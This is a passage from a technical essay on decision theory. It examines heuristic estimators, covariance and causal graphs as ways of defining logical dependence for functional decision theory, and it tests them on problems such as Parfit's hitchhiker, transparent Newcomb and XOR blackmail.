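Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. If nobody can prove anything about two statements A and B, this estimator gives each of their four combinations of truth and falsehood a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2 instead of 1. Another candidate works through a circuit of logic gates and treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one small example, it estimates that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 30/64, when the true probability is 1/4, because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate version tracks the correlations identified in an argument, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

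The main open problem is to accept sound heuristic arguments without accepting spurious ones. It is hard to state because nobody has defined "spurious". The 2022 paper therefore uses cases such as the twin primes, where a large revision to the accepted estimate would be a major discovery. An estimator passes if the accepted argument can be written in a formal language so that the estimate stays close to the accepted value, even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. An estimator could pass on any finite list of cases by memorizing the answers, so the test has to include cases that the estimator's designers haven't seen.

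Sometimes a heuristic estimate does need a large revision. One heuristic argument gives probability 1 that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected for a and b below a million. The equation has no such solutions. The estimate was wrong because it assumed that possible solutions were unrelated, when in fact every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula. Taking this into account moves the estimate from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. An agent that estimates a 75% chance of a match, just above its threshold of 5/7, therefore has no measure of how likely that estimate is to fall sharply.

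They think such collapses are rare. From a random sample of the 105 unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists, they judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75%. But they used their own standards of what is convincing, and they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

### From shared proofs to shared arguments

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes replacing the shortest proofs in its definition of dependence with heuristic arguments, because people become highly confident of many facts without a proof. The paper doesn't work out how to make this change, which is more complicated than it sounds.

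Any valid proof settles its statement, so it makes sense to ask for the shortest one. But an estimator has a default estimate for every statement, even with no arguments. The shortest heuristic argument is an empty one, and empty arguments have nothing in common. The definition therefore needs a standard for when an argument is good enough, such as raising the estimate to 90%.

Under that standard, the measure of overlap can make unrelated facts look negatively dependent. Suppose an argument of 100 symbols raises the probability of A to 90%, and one of 120 symbols does the same for an unrelated B. Together they raise the probability of "A and B" to only 81%. If raising it to 90% takes 260 symbols, the overlap is 100 + 120 − 260, or −40. Meanwhile, the program that reverses the agent's answer would still have a large positive overlap with it.

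Choosing between arguments is another difficulty. An argument that the agent cooperates might be based on a trace of its code, or on the fact that nearly all agents of the same design cooperate. Only the argument based on the code shares steps with an argument about an exact copy. Christiano and colleagues mention a possible criterion, surprise accounting, which counts each computation in an argument against it. This favours short explanations over long lists of results.

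Comparing arguments also requires crediting them for what they explain, and a single game offers very little to explain. At even odds, learning that two programs give the same answer carries one bit of surprise. Almost any argument takes more than one bit to write down, so the best argument would again be no argument. Over 1,000 games, an argument can explain more. If the near copy matches the agent in 900 of them, even odds leave 1,000 bits of surprise and odds of nine to one leave about 469. An argument for the 90% figure therefore improves the total if it takes fewer than about 531 bits. But someone has to choose the 1,000 games. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that a loss function, the kind of score that machine learning minimizes, could settle such trade-offs automatically. That function would still need a collection of cases to score.

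Heuristic arguments have one clear advantage over proofs here, because there may be a heuristic argument that the agent takes the option it rejects, even though there is no proof that it does.

### Using covariance instead

An estimator also offers a more direct measure of dependence, which doesn't require comparing the arguments at all. Let A be the statement that the agent cooperates and B the statement that its opponent does, and let AB be the statement that both do. Then their covariance, given the arguments in Π, is

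G(AB | Π) − G(A | Π) × G(B | Π).

Subjective covariance is the difference between the estimator's guess for "both cooperate" and the guess it would make by presuming independence. Christiano and colleagues define it in a footnote to explain a property they want estimators to have. Their formalism would also let one use it to define dependence between decisions, though they don't do so.

An opponent might be a near copy that runs the agent's code and then reverses the answer if a long calculation ends in a 7. The agent can see this from the code but has no time to run the calculation. A short proof shows that the two programs give the same answer unless the last digit is 7, and the presumption of independence gives a 7 a 10% chance, whatever the agent does. As before, c and d are the opponent's chances of cooperating if the agent cooperates and if it defects. If the estimator starts with a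 0.5 probability that the agent cooperates, it should behave as follows.

| Opponent | Estimate for "both cooperate" | Covariance | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Near copy | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposite program | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Remote digit of π | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns follow from linearity:

- c = G(B) + covariance ÷ G(A)
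- d = G(B) − covariance ÷ (1 − G(A))

Here all the estimates use the same arguments Π. To work out the value of each option, the agent needs only its estimates of A and B and the covariance.

This measure gives the strength of the dependence and whether it is positive or negative, and it also covers the option that the agent rejects. The near copy's 90% has a clearer meaning too, because it comes from arguments about this particular game, so nobody has to decide which other games are similar enough to count.

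This approach does depend on having the right arguments. The opponent in the earlier example always cooperates, but only after a short calculation if the agent cooperates and a long one if it defects. Before the agent runs either calculation, c and d are both 0.5, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 1.5, and the agent correctly defects. If the agent then runs only the short calculation, c rises to 1 but d stays at 0.5, and both options are worth 3. The agent has learned something true and relevant, but it no longer has a reason to prefer the correct option. Christiano and colleagues accept that even an ideal estimator will have this problem. A valid argument can by chance move an estimate in the wrong direction, and someone who selects arguments to mislead can usually succeed.

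A near copy is harder to handle when the agent knows it only by its record. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deductive estimators, which work from the structure of a problem and don't treat past cases as a sample of future ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs the estimator tries, although the only available argument implies that its output averages 0. A deductive estimator should count those 100 outputs as 1 and still expect an average of 0 on the rest. By the same reasoning, an agent that relies on a deductive estimator and can't make sense of its opponent's code would keep its estimate for the next game at 50%, even after 900 matches in 1,000 games, and would defect. This is a serious omission for decision-making, because the record is good evidence. A logical inductor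 learns from past cases and would use the record, so an agent would need both kinds of reasoning.

### When both answers are known

If Π includes proofs that the agent and its copy both cooperate, all three estimates are 1, and the covariance is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Covariance therefore disappears once we know the answers, as probabilistic dependence does.

The remedy is simpler, though, because the estimator uses only the arguments it receives. One can leave out the proofs of the two outputs and get a new estimate, without restoring an earlier state of the agent's mind. The estimate won't reflect the answer merely because someone could derive it from the remaining arguments. Christiano and colleagues note that an estimator that gets every constant right might still not estimate 2 × 2 as 4 until it receives an argument that does the multiplication.

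The agent still has to decide which arguments to leave out of Π, and covariance doesn't provide a rule for the hard cases. The near copy above is an easy case. Running the long calculation would show whether the two programs match without revealing what either does, so the result belongs in Π. A complete trace of the agent's code reveals its output and should stay out. A trace of the first 900 of the code's 1,000 steps is harder to classify, because it might leave little doubt about the output while also being the best evidence of how an edited version would differ.

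The coincidental match shows why a rule is necessary. The agent and the program that computes a digit of π have fixed outputs, so computing both proves that they are equal. Given an argument based on that proof, the estimator must assign A and B the same probability. If that probability stays at 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 and the coincidence looks like an exact copy. A sensible estimator would also use the two outputs computed in the proof to raise both estimates to 1, but none of the six properties requires this.

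### Attempts to pin down the estimator

The covariance approach assumes an estimator that nobody has built. Linearity and respect for proofs aren't enough to guarantee a good one. An algorithm that satisfies both exists for circuits of logic gates, but uninformative arguments change its estimates. An agent that relied on it might change its decision because of one of these arguments.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues proposed a further principle, that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If it expects the next argument to raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. They call one version of this iterated estimation:

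G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Here Π′ contains some of the arguments in Π. The equation requires the estimator's current estimate, based on Π′, to equal its estimate of what it would output given all of Π. A second version, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to have zero subjective covariance with any other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. If the error in the estimate of an opponent's choice did vary with the estimate of the agent's own choice, the estimator would have missed a dependence that it could have found from its arguments.

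Both properties require the estimator to estimate its own output. This makes them hard to use when searching for an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code, which is still unknown. An estimator might also satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing questions about its own output and returning the required answer, without reasoning any better.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a property they call accuracy, which requires errors to average out over a chosen distribution of problems. It failed in two test cases. In the first, they tried to combine two simple estimates of the expected product of several normally distributed variables. They proved that finding an accurate linear combination is #P-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. In the second, they estimated the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries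 and so can't be negative when none of the entries are. They could combine three estimates accurately, but the result was sometimes negative even for these matrices. A more natural combination avoided this but was no longer accurate. They also thought the choice of distribution was arbitrary, which is the same difficulty as choosing the games in which to count a near copy's matches. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute, and they had no alternative that satisfied them.

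The Alignment Research Center later studied whether good arguments exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the chance of this would be about e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>, which is already around 1 in 10<sup>445</sup> for n = 10.

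The conjecture says that some fast verifier accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable explanation of reasonable length, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given. Raising the 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, an open claim that most computer scientists believe is false. The Alignment Research Center believes the 99% version but expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it is so hard to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, though this doesn't make the conjecture itself more likely to be true.

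For decisions, the principle helps to separate a coincidental match from a real connection. One match between two programs has a 50% chance of happening and needs no explanation. Twenty matches in a row would happen by chance about once in a million, so there is probably a reason for them. That inference depends on how many programs someone searched to find the match. Hilton, in a discussion of the conjecture, notes that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, we should expect about ten such occurrences. Similarly, an agent that searches 1,000 unrelated programs will probably find one that matched it in its last ten games. Even if a match has an explanation, the conjecture implies only that the explanation exists, and the agent may not find it in time.

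In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, to do at least as well as sampling. Sampling means running a program on random inputs and averaging the results. Given a short explanation of the program's structure, an estimator should be as accurate as sampling in the same time, without treating the inputs it has tried as representative. An early version of this goal had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The revised version closes it by requiring estimates in many randomly chosen contexts, so that one memorized number isn't enough. An argument that two programs match in a particular game has the same loophole, since it could consist only of the claim that they match. Testing the argument on many games would close the loophole, but someone would again have to choose the games.

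The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has since used this approach to estimate the average output of untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer instead of running the network on actual inputs. For the same error, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. They often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimized the code for the hardware.

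This is the best evidence so far that starting from simple independence assumptions and correcting them systematically can give better estimates than sampling. But an untrained network has random weights, so there is little hidden structure for the method to miss. Training can create correlations that the method doesn't track, and extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem. Two agents that share code are more like a trained network, because the dependence between them comes from specific structure.

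### Do logic and statistics belong together?

A more basic objection is that the programme tries to merge two unrelated kinds of reasoning. A proof shows what must be true, while a statistical model assumes that something behaves randomly and is useful when that assumption is roughly right. The twin primes may just be a subject where both are useful, which is weak evidence for a theory that covers both. The claim that two bits are independent when part of a program is modelled as random is a mathematical claim about the model, and it needs an ordinary proof. The important step is judging whether the model suits the program, and it is not obvious that any general rule could do that.

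The near copy that reverses its answer after a 7 seems to be a good reply to the claim that combining logical and statistical reasoning makes no sense. The 90% estimate needs both a logical step, which shows that the two programs otherwise run the same code, and a statistical step, which treats the last digit of an unfinished calculation as random. Explanations of surprising circuits can likewise combine a theorem about one part with an assumption of randomness about another, so a verifier for them would have to handle both. The example doesn't show that one formalism can handle every combination, and the failures since 2022 suggest that a general estimator will be hard to find. Progress on restricted classes of programs looks more likely.

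Even a good estimator would have trouble with deliberately disguised programs. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling works just as well on a circuit in scrambled code, whereas an efficient proof requires unscrambling it. Heuristic arguments based on structure probably have the same limitation as proofs. An agent that meets its exact copy in scrambled code may find no argument connecting the two. It would then presume independence and defect, and so would the copy if the agent's code looked equally scrambled to it.

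## Which of two dependent facts depends on the other?

The covariance of two statements, the overlap between their proofs, and algorithmic mutual information (the program length saved by describing two strings together) are the same in either order, so they don't show which statement depends on the other. Functional decision theory (FDT) also needs a direction, because an agent has to separate the facts its choice would change from the facts its choice only reflects.

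Suppose an estimator expects the agent and its opponent to give the same answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. If they match because the opponent runs a slightly edited version of the agent's code, FDT values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4. But the programs might instead share only a first step, which checks whether a certain large number is prime, and both usually cooperate if it is. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether the number is prime, so the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability q, and defecting is better by 1 + q. The covariance between the two answers can be the same in both cases.

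*Operationalizing FDT* illustrates the direction of dependence with two examples. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that the agent's algorithm takes one box causes the money to be in that box. The second example is from arithmetic. Exactly two pairs of positive powers of 3 and 5 lie 2 apart: 3 and 5, and 25 and 27. The fact that 27 − 25 = 2 helps to cause this count to be two, but not vice versa. The essay proposes to define this direction by conditional independence, as ordinary causal graphs do.

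### Reading direction from a third fact

Suppose a reasoner gives a lemma a 50% chance of being true. Theorems A and B each have a 90% chance of being true if the lemma is true and a 30% chance if it is false, independently of each other. Each theorem then has a 60% chance overall. A proof of B makes the lemma more likely, which raises the probability of A to 75%. But once someone has proved the lemma, the probability of A is 90%, and a proof of B does not change that.

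In TsviBT's example, X and Y are unrelated bits and Z is their XOR. Learning Y helps a reasoner predict X only if the reasoner knows Z, and then Y determines X exactly. Knowing a shared result like Z therefore creates a dependence, instead of removing one as knowing a shared source does. Z is a collider, a node with two arrows pointing into it, and colliders make it possible to orient arrows.

| Graph | Are A and C independent? | Are they independent once B is known? |
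|---|---|---|
| A → B → C, or A ← B ← C, or A ← B → C | no | yes |
| A → B ← C | yes | no |
| arrows between all three, in any directions without a loop | no | no |

With only two facts, no independence test can show which one depends on the other. Three labelled facts allow 25 graphs without loops, and the tests can uniquely identify only four: the three colliders and the graph with no arrows. This matters if A is the agent's output and C is its opponent's. In the chain A → B → C, the opponent's output depends on the agent's. The reversed chain and the fork A ← B → C fit the same probabilities, but in those graphs changing the agent's output would leave the opponent's the same.

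A third fact can show which way the dependence runs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor's program has a bug that reverses its predictions, and that the bug is unrelated to what the agent's algorithm does. If someone opens the opaque box and finds the money, then learning that the program has the bug shows that the agent takes both boxes. The contents of the box are therefore a collider, meaning that they depend on both the agent's algorithm and the bug.

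A predictor that was certain to be right would provide no such clue, and neither would an exact copy. The decision function's output, the agent's act and the copy's act always agree, so knowing any one of them makes the other two certain. Each pair is therefore independent given the third, and the tests give no reason to treat the function, rather than the copy's act, as the source.

XOR has a similar problem if X and Y each have exactly a 50% chance of being 1. X and Z are then independent too, and any two of the three bits determine the third, so nothing identifies Z as the result. If X has a 60% chance of being 1 and Y a 70% chance, learning that X is 1 lowers the chance that Z is 1 from 46% to 30%, and the tests can identify Z as the collider.

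These failures violate faithfulness, the assumption that every independence comes from the shape of the graph and not from a coincidence in the probabilities. Physical systems rarely violate it if the probabilities for each node are set independently. Logical facts are more likely to violate it, because a reasoner that knows nothing about two bits will assign each a probability of exactly 50%, and exact copies agree by design.

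### The algorithmic Markov condition

These tests use probabilities, so they stop working once the reasoner knows the facts. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, developed a version for single objects that needs no probabilities. They had in mind cases such as two similar texts, where one author may have copied the other or both may have copied a third. Let K(x | z) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given z. Up to a constant, the information that x and y share beyond z is

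I(x : y | z) = K(x | z) + K(y | z) − K(x, y | z).

Under the algorithmic Markov condition, an object shares no further information with its non-effects once the shortest description of its direct causes is given. Suppose z is a string of 1,000 random bits, and two people each copy it and add 100 random bits of their own. Their strings share about 1,000 bits of information, but given z, they share none. Conditioning on a collider, or common effect, can make its causes dependent. Two unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits share no information, but given their bit-by-bit XOR, they share about 1,000 bits.

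Janzing and Schölkopf prove that several statements of the condition are equivalent. In one, the length of the shortest joint description is the sum of the lengths needed to describe each object from its direct causes. They also prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an extra input, provided that the extra inputs share no information. They take it as a first principle that real causal mechanisms are independent in this way. If a network violates the condition because two objects arise by the same complicated rule, Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link that explains the resemblance.

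The extra inputs are the first problem for mathematical facts. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same long binary string. The match would normally be evidence that they communicated. But if the string is the binary form of a well-known number, a short program can print it, so the two copies share very little information and the match could be a coincidence. That reasoning is sensible for people, but the output of every short program contains similarly little information. If 500 bits of code print a million digits, those digits contain at most about 500 bits of algorithmic information, however long they took to compute.

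The theorems also hold only up to a constant, and every fixed mathematical fact has constant complexity. Read strictly, they therefore make all fixed mathematical facts independent, so every graph passes the test, including one with all its arrows reversed. If two calculators at opposite ends of the universe showed the same sum, their agreement would need no explanation, but FDT relies on exactly this kind of dependence.

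A limit on running time would make long computations count, but it would undermine the proofs, which use a chain rule: describing x and then y takes the same total length as describing y and then x. Take two random primes of 1,000 bits each and their product. Describing the primes takes about 2,000 bits, and the product then follows by multiplication. Describing the product also takes about 2,000 bits, but if factoring is as hard as it seems, a fast program needs extra information to recover the primes from it. The total is therefore longer when the product comes first. This difference might help to orient arrows, since it suggests that the product depends on its factors, but a theory based on it would need new proofs. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss practical replacements for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, but their main theorems concern Kolmogorov complexity itself.

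Other assumptions are also doubtful for mathematics. The graph can't contain loops, but some theorems imply each other. For example, the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory. The mechanisms must be computable, which rules out the halting oracle that proof-based UDT uses. Finally, someone has to choose what background information to assume. Even unrelated people have very similar genomes, so similarity suggests a special relationship only if it exceeds what all humans share. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that causality is relative to background information. In mathematics, the corresponding choice is which lemmas to take for granted.

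### Choosing between equivalent graphs

Janzing and Schölkopf also use description length to choose between graphs that independence tests can't distinguish. Following Lemeire and Dirkx, they accept a graph only if the shortest description of all the probabilities consists of separate descriptions of how each variable depends on its direct causes. If those descriptions share information, the graph is suspect.

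Suppose the agent takes one box with probability 70%, and the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. If the arrow runs from agent to box, two unrelated numbers, 70% and 90%, describe everything. If the arrow is reversed, the description needs three numbers, which are the chance that the box is full (66%), the chance that the agent takes one box if it is full (about 95%), and the chance that the agent does so if it is empty (about 21%). These three numbers are related in a way that the reversed graph doesn't explain, so the rule favours the arrow from agent to box. If the agent's probability were 50%, both directions would need the same two numbers and the rule would favour neither.

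For physical variables, the main difficulty is that nobody knows the exact probabilities. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) mentions an earlier argument that this makes the rule hard to test. Logical facts raise a further problem because the probabilities belong to a reasoner, which may have calculated the 66% from the 70% and 90%. The simpler description would then reflect the order in which the reasoner built its model, which is evidence about the facts only if it had a good reason to build the model that way.

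### Is there more to causality than independence?

*Operationalizing FDT* concedes that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but says that conditional independence is the only part of causality that matters here and should settle most cases. Real causal graphs are very rich, so if X does not cause Y, some relation among other facts will probably show it. The bug in the predictor's program is one such relation.

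The essay cites a similar view from Paul Christiano, who argues in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* that, for someone who follows EDT, statistical relationships are "the whole story about causality", at least for making decisions. If an agent's beliefs fit a causal graph and it considers everything that influences its decision, conditioning on an act gives the same answer as intervening on it. Logical facts can have the same statistical relationships as physical ones, so the view extends to them.

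In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber likewise argues that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. But he starts with a causal model whose equations already have a direction, so his thesis doesn't explain where the direction comes from.

A reader of Christiano's post objected that A → B → C and A ← B ← C express the same statistical beliefs. Christiano replied that they differ once the graph includes the agent's decision, with an arrow from the decision to A. The decision is then correlated with C in the first chain but independent of C in the second, where A is a collider. The second chain still can't be distinguished from the fork A ← B → C, but this is harmless because the decision doesn't affect C in either.

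This reply is good when the decision can vary independently of the other causes of A. A deterministic program's output has causes such as the sums its code performs. If the agent accounts for all of them, its output is certain, and the probabilities conditional on any other output are undefined. Another reader pointed out that conditioning and intervening agree only for acts that have some chance of happening. Adding a little random noise to the act would avoid the undefined probabilities, but it can change the dependence, as it did for the near copies that learned to defect by exploring on separate schedules. If the agent leaves some causes out, a prime number that both programs check can look like a copy again.

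On the opposing view, a causal graph also describes the effects of interventions, so graphs that fit the same probabilities can still differ. Setting A to a new value changes C in the chain A → B → C but not in the fork A ← B → C. An experiment can show which graph is right for a drug and a disease, but no experiment could do this for logical facts, because nobody can make a program give an output that it doesn't give. This somewhat supports the essay's view, since it is hard to take seriously a difference that no evidence could reveal. But the difference matters because of the agent's payoff table, and the agent has to choose one of the graphs.

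In practice, people still settle such cases by intuition. The procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* starts with an intuitive guess at the arrows, then revises the graph until it matches the conditional independences. When several graphs match, the original guess determines which one to use. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that a proper formalization would have to eliminate the guess.

### Do some theorems explain others?

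Mathematicians often say that one theorem holds because of another, which suggests another way to decide which fact depends on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle already distinguished proofs that only establish a fact from proofs that also give the reason for it.

Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, discusses Mark Steiner's example of two proofs that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The first checks the formula for 1 and shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The second writes the sum forwards, then backwards underneath, so that each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. Steiner thought that only the second proof explains the result. Gijsbers agrees, because that proof also shows how the answer changes for other series. With the first n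 odd numbers, each column adds up to 2n, so the sum is n².

Gijsbers compares the series with a different one, which avoids asking what the original series' sum would be if it had properties it couldn't have. But someone has to choose the cases to compare. He also finds that comparing cases doesn't always show which fact explains which, so he adds a counterpart of interventions to recover the direction. He concludes that the direction is subjective because it doesn't depend on the structure of mathematics itself. He doesn't regard this as a defect, since he finds the same subjectivity in causal explanation.

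In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) consider what would happen if impossible mathematical claims were true. They hold some facts fixed, change the one in question and trace how the change affects the rest. They apply this method to North American cicadas, some of which emerge every 13 years. One explanation is that 13 is prime, so few predators with regular life cycles would coincide with them. If 13 had the factors 2 and 6, predators with two-year and six-year cycles would coincide with them too, and a 13-year cycle would lose its advantage. To suppose this, Baron and colleagues replace multiplication with an operation that gives 13 when applied to 2 and 6 but otherwise works as usual.

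Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, replies that the change can't stay so small. The new operation still makes 2 × 3 equal to 6, so 2 × (2 × 3) is 13. But 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is still 12, so (2 × 2) × 3 is 12. Her derivation assumes that it doesn't matter which pair one multiplies first. Baron and colleagues could avoid the contradiction by dropping that assumption, but their operation would then lack a basic property of multiplication. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* raises the related objection that such a supposition is no longer about the natural numbers.

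*A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) extends the method to theorems that explain other theorems. For example, the product of three consecutive numbers is always divisible by 6 because at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3. Kasirzadeh describes the paper's rule as holding the "upstream" mathematics fixed as far as possible and letting the "downstream" mathematics change. But upstream facts are the ones the altered fact depends on, so anyone applying the rule must already know the direction of dependence. FDT also requires this direction to be known beforehand when it takes its graph as an input.

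Checking which counterfactuals are true also doesn't reveal the direction of dependence. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, notes that two facts can each depend counterfactually on the other even when only one explains the other. Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, raises the same objection for explanations within mathematics, while granting that counterfactuals with impossible premises can be informative.

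### Explanation and decision

Even an agreed account of mathematical explanation might not give the directions of dependence needed to make a decision. The order of explanation matches the order of dependence in Newcomb's problem and in the count of powers, but the two can differ when the explanation is a general theorem.

Suppose someone proves that every program built from a certain template cooperates with its copies. The theorem seems to explain why an agent built from this template and its copy both cooperate. But if the agent treats its own output as depending on the theorem, it holds the theorem fixed when it imagines defecting. The copy then still cooperates, and defecting appears to earn 5. To see that defecting would earn only 1, the agent has to treat the theorem as depending on its own output, so that if it defected, the theorem would be false and the copy would defect too.

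The order of computation is a more promising guide. An opponent that runs the agent's code computes the agent's output as a step toward its own, so the opponent's output clearly depends on the agent's. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor might have proved a theorem about everything built from the agent's template without running the agent. Neither computation would then use the other's result, so the order of computation would not show that the money depends on the agent's choice, even though defenders of FDT would still want the agent to take one box.

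## How does a decision theory use logical dependence to choose?

*Operationalizing FDT* gives a procedure for turning a graph of logical facts into a choice. Once the agent has guessed a graph and revised it to fit the conditional independences, it applies the logical do-operator to each option, which alters the graph to represent the agent's algorithm choosing that option. The agent then takes the option with the highest expected utility.

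The do-operator raises a new problem, because the agent may know facts that would have been false if it had chosen differently.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her when they arrive, and she can't enforce payment. The rescue is worth 1,000 to the agent, and paying costs 1. The agent is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

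An agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses to pay, because the rescue has already happened and refusing leaves it with 1,000 instead of 999. But a driver who foresees the refusal leaves the agent in the desert, where it gets 0.

In the FDT graph, one arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to the driver's prediction, and another runs from the prediction to "I am in town". If the algorithm pays, the driver rescues the agent and the agent ends up with 999, but if the algorithm refuses, the agent gets 0, so the algorithm pays.

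The agent can reach this conclusion only by setting aside the fact that it is in town. CDT doesn't have this complication. A CDT agent represents an act by cutting the arrows that lead into it and then supposing that it happens. Forgetting everything downstream of the act would change nothing, because the agent hasn't yet observed those future effects. In the hitchhiker's logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of the choice and the agent can already see that it is true, so forgetting it changes the answer.

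The operator can cut the incoming arrows or leave them, and it can keep the downstream facts or forget them, which gives four versions. To compare them, suppose that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. (If she were never wrong, no agent could be in town and refuse to pay, so the agent would have no conditional probabilities for that case.)

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
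|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | refuses (999 for paying, 1,000 for refusing) | pays (989 for paying, 10 for refusing) |
| Leave incoming arrows | refuses (999 and 1,000); this is EDT | pays (989 and 10) |

Once the agent forgets that it is in town, paying is worth 0.99 × 999, or about 989, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. Paying remains better as long as the driver is right at least slightly more than half the time. Cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference here, because everything upstream of the agent's choice affects the driver only through that choice, if at all.

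The agent has to forget that it is in town but remember that drivers rescue people who will pay. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open how to forget selectively, both here and when measuring dependence between known facts.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the need to forget by giving the graph a separate node for each observation the agent might make. One node represents what the decision function outputs on seeing the town, and another what it outputs on seeing the desert. The agent uses its observation only to pick which node to set. They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees two full boxes sets the node for "what I do on seeing two full boxes", and finds that leaving the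 $1,000 has an expected value of $990,010, while taking it has an expected value of $11,000. It therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it can see that taking it wouldn't empty the second box.

Both methods can make an agent lose a lot in the case that actually occurs. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer threatens to run a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless it pays her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but with probability 0.09% she wrongly predicts this of an agent that would refuse. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. It refuses even when the program is already running and refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents that refuse lose less on average. Someone who finds it absurd can still say that the hitchhiker should pay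 if it committed to paying while in the desert. The disagreement is about whether an agent that made no commitment should act as though it had.

### A proof instead of a blackmail letter

XOR blackmail, which began as an argument against EDT, helps to decide whether to cut the incoming arrows, while the hitchhiker problem does not. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

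Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. If 1% of houses have them, an agent that always pays loses $10,990 on average: $10,000 from termites and $990 from paying when it receives the letter in the other 99% of cases. An agent that never pays loses only the $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent refuses to pay because no arrow runs from its decision function to the termites.

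*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that once the letter has arrived, it is logically impossible for the agent to refuse and find no termites. An EDT agent that sees the problem coming can also commit in advance to refusing. This position is consistent, but an agent that holds it will pay whenever it has not committed in time.

The logical version in *Operationalizing FDT* replaces the letter with a proof. Early in its life, the agent proves that exactly one of two statements is true: "I burn $10" and "I will die soon". It also finds that burning the money is not upstream of dying. Suppose the agent assigns dying a value of −1,000,000 and put the chance of dying at 10% before it found the proof. If it cuts the arrows into its decision, the chance stays at 10% whatever it does. Burning the money is then worth −100,010 and keeping it −100,000, so the agent keeps it. If it leaves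 those arrows in place, it will live if it burns the money and die if it keeps it. Burning is then worth −10 and keeping −1,000,000, so the agent burns the $10.

This assumes that the link between burning and dying lies upstream of the agent's choice, for example in a third fact that both depend on. But one could also draw "exactly one of these is true" as its own node, with an arrow from each statement. That node is a collider downstream of the choice, so an agent that forgets downstream facts also forgets the link. The four versions of the operator then give different answers.

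| Version of the operator | If the link is upstream | If the link is a downstream node |
|---|---|---|
| Cut arrows, keep downstream facts | keeps the $10 | burns it |
| Cut arrows, forget downstream facts | keeps the $10 | keeps the $10 |
| Leave arrows, keep downstream facts (EDT) | burns it | burns it |
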